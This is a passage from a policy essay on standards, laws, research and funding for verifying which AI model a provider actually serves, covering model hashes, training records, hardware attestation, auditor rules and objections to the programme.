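| OpenSSF Model Signing | Industry specification since June 2025 | Signed list of a model's files |

Neither of the two adopted standards at the top specifies how to compute a model's identity. RFC 9943 describes a general design for transparency logs, which a developer could use for model releases as easily as for software. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists it as the working group's only finished standard. The working group's programming interface for such logs is awaiting publication, and the IETF's steering group will consider another of the working group's documents on 17 December.

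The same page lists 39 related drafts that the group has not adopted. About half of the titles mention AI models or agents. One draft covers logging released weights and confirming which weights a machine has activated, and another covers recording an evaluation's criteria before the evaluation runs. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's design for signed records, which reached its expiry date on 2 October, lists AI Act articles that it would help providers meet, but the list is Sharif's own interpretation and has no legal force. *VAP Framework* (2026), another draft, raises the question of whether the IETF needs to coordinate work on AI provenance. It probably does, because so many of the proposals overlap.

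EN 18286 carries the most legal weight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its entry into force to 14 October. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But EN 18286 covers a company's quality management procedures, and these can be excellent without giving customers any way to check which model they are using.

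The two logging standards support Article 12 of the AI Act, on record-keeping. Neither was final when Smith (2026) reported on them in *Two standards, one architecture*. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. Such a log could help an auditor find out when a provider changed a component, but it would not replace a record of how the developer trained the model.

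*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, comes closest to requiring a model identity. The only compulsory field in its template for a model is "identifying descriptors", which must be sufficient for a reader to determine whether a given model is the one described. A hash in the documentation could let someone who has the weights check this, although the template does not prescribe one. No written description is enough for a hosted model, because the customer cannot see what the provider has loaded.

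The draft also defines a model as its architecture and weights alone, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would count as one model. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems to future work because they found too little established practice to standardise and no principled way to choose which components to include. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked NIST for more system-level guidance, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and says the next revision may be final. NIST will then submit it to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI, where other members can change or reject it.

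### What to standardise first

The identifier and manifest format is nearly ready because the OpenSSF specification already works. A standards body would need to add a fixed order for the tensors and, for hosted systems, a component list. It should also publish a few small test models with known hashes, so that developers can immediately check whether their programs follow the rules.

With a common identifier, a regulator or standards body could set up a public model registry. For each product name, the registry would list the root hashes the name has referred to, with dates. It would not need to hold any weights. If a registry had existed in April 2025, a researcher could have looked up which version of GPT-4o was in service on a given day. The registry's operator would have to control who may add entries under a name, since a dishonest reseller could otherwise register a cheaper model as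 the original. Entries would still be only the provider's statements until somebody checked them against the running system.

The training record comes next. CycloneDX, SPDX and C2PA already have fields for much of it, so most of the remaining work is to agree on which fields are compulsory. The most important additions would be a commitment before training starts, a chain of checkpoints, and entries for abandoned runs. In the template by Amironesei and Dunietz, information about training is optional. But anyone may write a profile, which is an add-on for a particular industry, region or level of risk and can make optional fields compulsory. If the template becomes a standard, a regulator could use a profile to require training records for the largest models without waiting for ISO/IEC to revise the template.

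The IETF already has a general architecture for hardware attestation, but providers still need to agree on where a report should record the model's identity. *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), an individual draft, defines fields for the integrity of a model's weights and the origin of its training data. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each answer, containing the model's identity and hashes of the prompt and the answer. The receipt is only evidence, and a verifier still has to assess the machine that produced it. A common profile should also specify who publishes the expected measurements and what happens to old attestations after researchers find a flaw in a chip.

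Statistical tests of identity are further from a standard. NIST has published an outline for a general framework on AI testing, which would help practitioners design tests but would not set a procedure for detecting substituted models. A poor procedure could harm honest companies. API-TAIL, for example, raised many false alarms when its list of legitimate settings was incomplete. A protocol should therefore require auditors to report which reference copy and settings they used, how many requests they sent, and the chances of a false alarm and of a missed substitution.

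Audit prompts should stay secret, because a provider that had seen them could recognise an audit. Taylor answers a similar worry by pointing out that cryptographers publish their algorithms and still keep data safe. The comparison works for audits if the method is public and the prompts are secret, because the prompts then serve as the key.

Nobody yet has good rules for when a changed system needs a new identity. Separate hashes for each component show which ones changed, but somebody must still decide which test results remain valid. For example, a standard might accept old refusal test results after an update to the serving software if the new version gave exactly the same answers to a set of secret prompts. Researchers would have to test how well such rules predict changes in behaviour before a standards body could adopt them.

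### The laws that create demand

What counts as a changed system will soon matter for legal compliance as well as research. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law is one of several that took effect in 2026 or will soon.

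| Law | Date | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
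| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Developers publish frameworks and transparency reports, and pay for annual independent audits |

None of these main duties obliges a developer to give its models an identity that outsiders can check. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* comes closest, but it is part of a code of practice for general-purpose models that Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes as voluntary. The form has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, "where available", such as a secure hash for a model whose files the developer distributes or a web address for a service. A web address does not establish which model is behind it. For modified models, the form also has an entry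 for the names and versions of the originals.

The laws still give people reasons to want better identifiers. An auditor in Illinois who signs a report in 2028 will need to state which model it covers. European officials who use their power to evaluate a model will want to know that customers receive the same one. A company accused of hiding an incident could use a fixed identity to show which version was involved.

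Rules for auditors may be quicker to introduce than new rules for models. California's SB 813 instructs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an audit. Virginia has commissioned recommendations on licensing auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The Californian working groups could require every audit report to contain the root hash of the system tested, a small change that would not need a new law.

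Standards bodies should start soon. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC was preparing to send its quality management standard out for comment, and even with an accelerated procedure, the standard took another year to come into force. At that pace, a standard for model identity would have to reach the comment stage around the start of 2027 to be ready for the first Illinois audits.

### What universities can contribute

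Economists would call much of this research a public good. Once somebody publishes a better way to detect substituted models, every customer can use it for free, including customers of the inventor's competitors. So a company has little reason to pay for such work unless the work also protects its own products, and even less reason to look for flaws in checks it has just passed. Universities already employ cryptographers and chip security specialists, and a professor who doesn't sell models, chips or audits is in a better position to report that a method has failed.

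The AViD workshop, held in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, gives some support to this view. The non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could verify AI development. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists 11 speakers, seven of them from universities, including MIT, Harvard and Waterloo. Academic researchers also discovered the cheap physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors.

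Companies have nevertheless produced several of the leading results. Gensyn carried out the largest exactly repeatable training run described earlier, and Anthropic led the work on FlashProve. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic had promised a prototype of provable inference, and it delivered one less than six months after the workshop. Companies have the chips, large models and engineers that such systems require. EPFL and MIT also contributed to FlashProve, so universities may achieve more by working with companies than by trying to build the same systems separately.

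Universities are most needed for work that companies have little reason to do well, such as breaking existing verification methods and finding their theoretical limits. But a university laboratory is not fully independent if it relies on a developer for chips, money or access to models. Brundage and colleagues propose that all auditors disclose financial relationships and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. Academic groups that test verification methods should do the same.

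Brundage and colleagues also see academics as a source of auditors, and think it may be difficult to find enough disinterested auditors in time without them. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors have many of the necessary skills, and could earn money from part-time audits after extra training. A student who hopes to work for the audited company would have a conflict of interest, so the waiting periods would matter for students too.

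### Research that still needs doing

Determinism would help almost every method that repeats a computation, but it is hard to achieve on clusters with thousands of chips without slowing them by more than a few per cent. Without determinism, a small rounding difference in a mixture-of-experts model can send a token to a different expert and change the rest of the answer. At AViD, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with such differences when an auditor regenerates a model's answers.

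Proofs of answers have advanced quickly. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* describes a tenfold improvement over earlier systems, which needed more than 1,000 times the computation of the answer. By November, FlashProve had reduced this to about 72 times. Proofs of training are far behind, and researchers have not yet extended them to mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on the narrower problem of proving how much computation a developer used.

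Showing that a developer's records are complete requires other kinds of evidence. The AViD agenda included the question of how to count the computing used in multi-stage training, where a developer might use one model to write training data, a second to score answers, and a third as the product. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp are studying whether a chip's power use reveals the type of work it is doing, and Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed tests of what a chip's memory contains. These measurements do not rely on the developer's own records, but they would still miss small acts with large consequences, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues give this example and suggest supplementing technical accounts with rewards for whistleblowers.

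Independent attacks deserve more of the effort. Brundage and colleagues want teams to forge attestations, evade monitoring and build hidden systems, so that auditors know what the defences can withstand. The HAWK signature scheme is a precedent from cryptography, as its weakness came to light before anyone had standardised it. A university could organise a similar contest for model identity, in which some teams would secretly substitute models or falsify training records and others would try to detect them. It could also include honest providers that had only optimised their software, because researchers need to learn to tell harmless changes from manipulation.

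Such teams also need permission to test commercial systems. A researcher who sends thousands of unusual requests may lose their account or receive a legal threat. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbours", promises by developers or governments to protect people who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Developers could make these promises without waiting for legislation.

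### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues call on philanthropists, governments and frontier AI companies to fund an auditability research and development portfolio. It covers confidential evaluations, proofs of training, devices that detect changes, model fingerprints, formal verification and the attacks just described. They also ask the leading companies to try out the methods in real audits with researchers and governments. They don't list universities or standards bodies as funders, which is reasonable, since neither usually has large sums to give.

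Brundage and colleagues propose a new non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work. Several governments could endorse it and appoint members of its board. The IETF and ISO/IEC could then concentrate on technical formats, where their experience is most useful, and universities could test the methods and train the staff.

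The funding announced at AViD was mostly for short projects and new organisations. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, with applications due about three weeks later. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join an organisation in the field. IFP, a Washington think tank, offered $10,000 and help finding further funding for winning proposals. Such funding can support a prototype, but a doctoral student, a chip-security laboratory or a project on training proofs needs funding for several years.

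Audit sales are unlikely to fund such long projects soon. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a British government paper, estimated that 524 companies contributed about £1 billion to the UK economy in 2024 by assessing AI systems. Independent firms were a relatively small part of that market. Government research grants are therefore the most plausible source of long-term funding independent of the companies being examined.

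### Objections to this programme

A standard written now may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues share this concern, since standards bodies often take years to update a document while AI changes within months. But a rushed standard could be published with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that members may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the comment stage goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. These risks are a good reason to standardise hashing and manifests now and leave statistical tests for later. Each identifier should also name its hash algorithm and the version of its rules, so that users can replace either.

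Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer could publish a perfect manifest for a model that it does not serve, and an auditor paid by the developer could accept it without looking further. Detailed rules may make this worse if companies focus on satisfying the rules and neglect their purpose. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. To catch a company that had only filled in the form, the second auditor could hash the weights on a running server or demand proofs for randomly chosen answers.

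Developers who publish their weights could face the most paperwork, even though their models are the easiest to check. Signing costs little, but detailed training records and hardware attestation cost much more, and a university group or volunteer may have no compliance staff. Rules can require a signed manifest from every publisher and a full training record from only the largest developers. New York's revenue threshold already follows the same principle. A small developer that fine-tunes a public model could record only the original model's hash, the fine-tuning data and the settings used.

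Trade secrets create a more serious conflict. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that details which help a customer judge a model can also help an attacker or reveal personal information. Commitments reduce the problem, but a competitor may still be able to infer from the dates and number of log entries when a large run started and how often it restarted. A developer could combine many entries under one root or use a log that only approved auditors can read. A restricted log makes it harder for the public to notice missing entries, so the auditors would need a duty to report them.

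Some experts would spend the money on people first. Taylor says the main mistake of the US government's 2023 safety effort was that it lacked the funding and access to place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Brundage and colleagues also consider embedded auditors, whom they compare to the officials who work inside large banks and nuclear power plants. An embedded auditor can ask why a training run stopped or notice that staff avoid a certain question, and can start work without a breakthrough in cryptography.

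This is a strong argument about what to buy in the next year or two, but it does not justify delaying the identifier standard. The standard costs little and would make the auditors' findings more useful, because an inspector who hears about a troubling test result needs to know which model produced it. Expensive proofs of training can be deployed later, but governments that expect to need them in 2030 would have to start funding the research several years earlier, while inspectors and embedded auditors do most of the checking.
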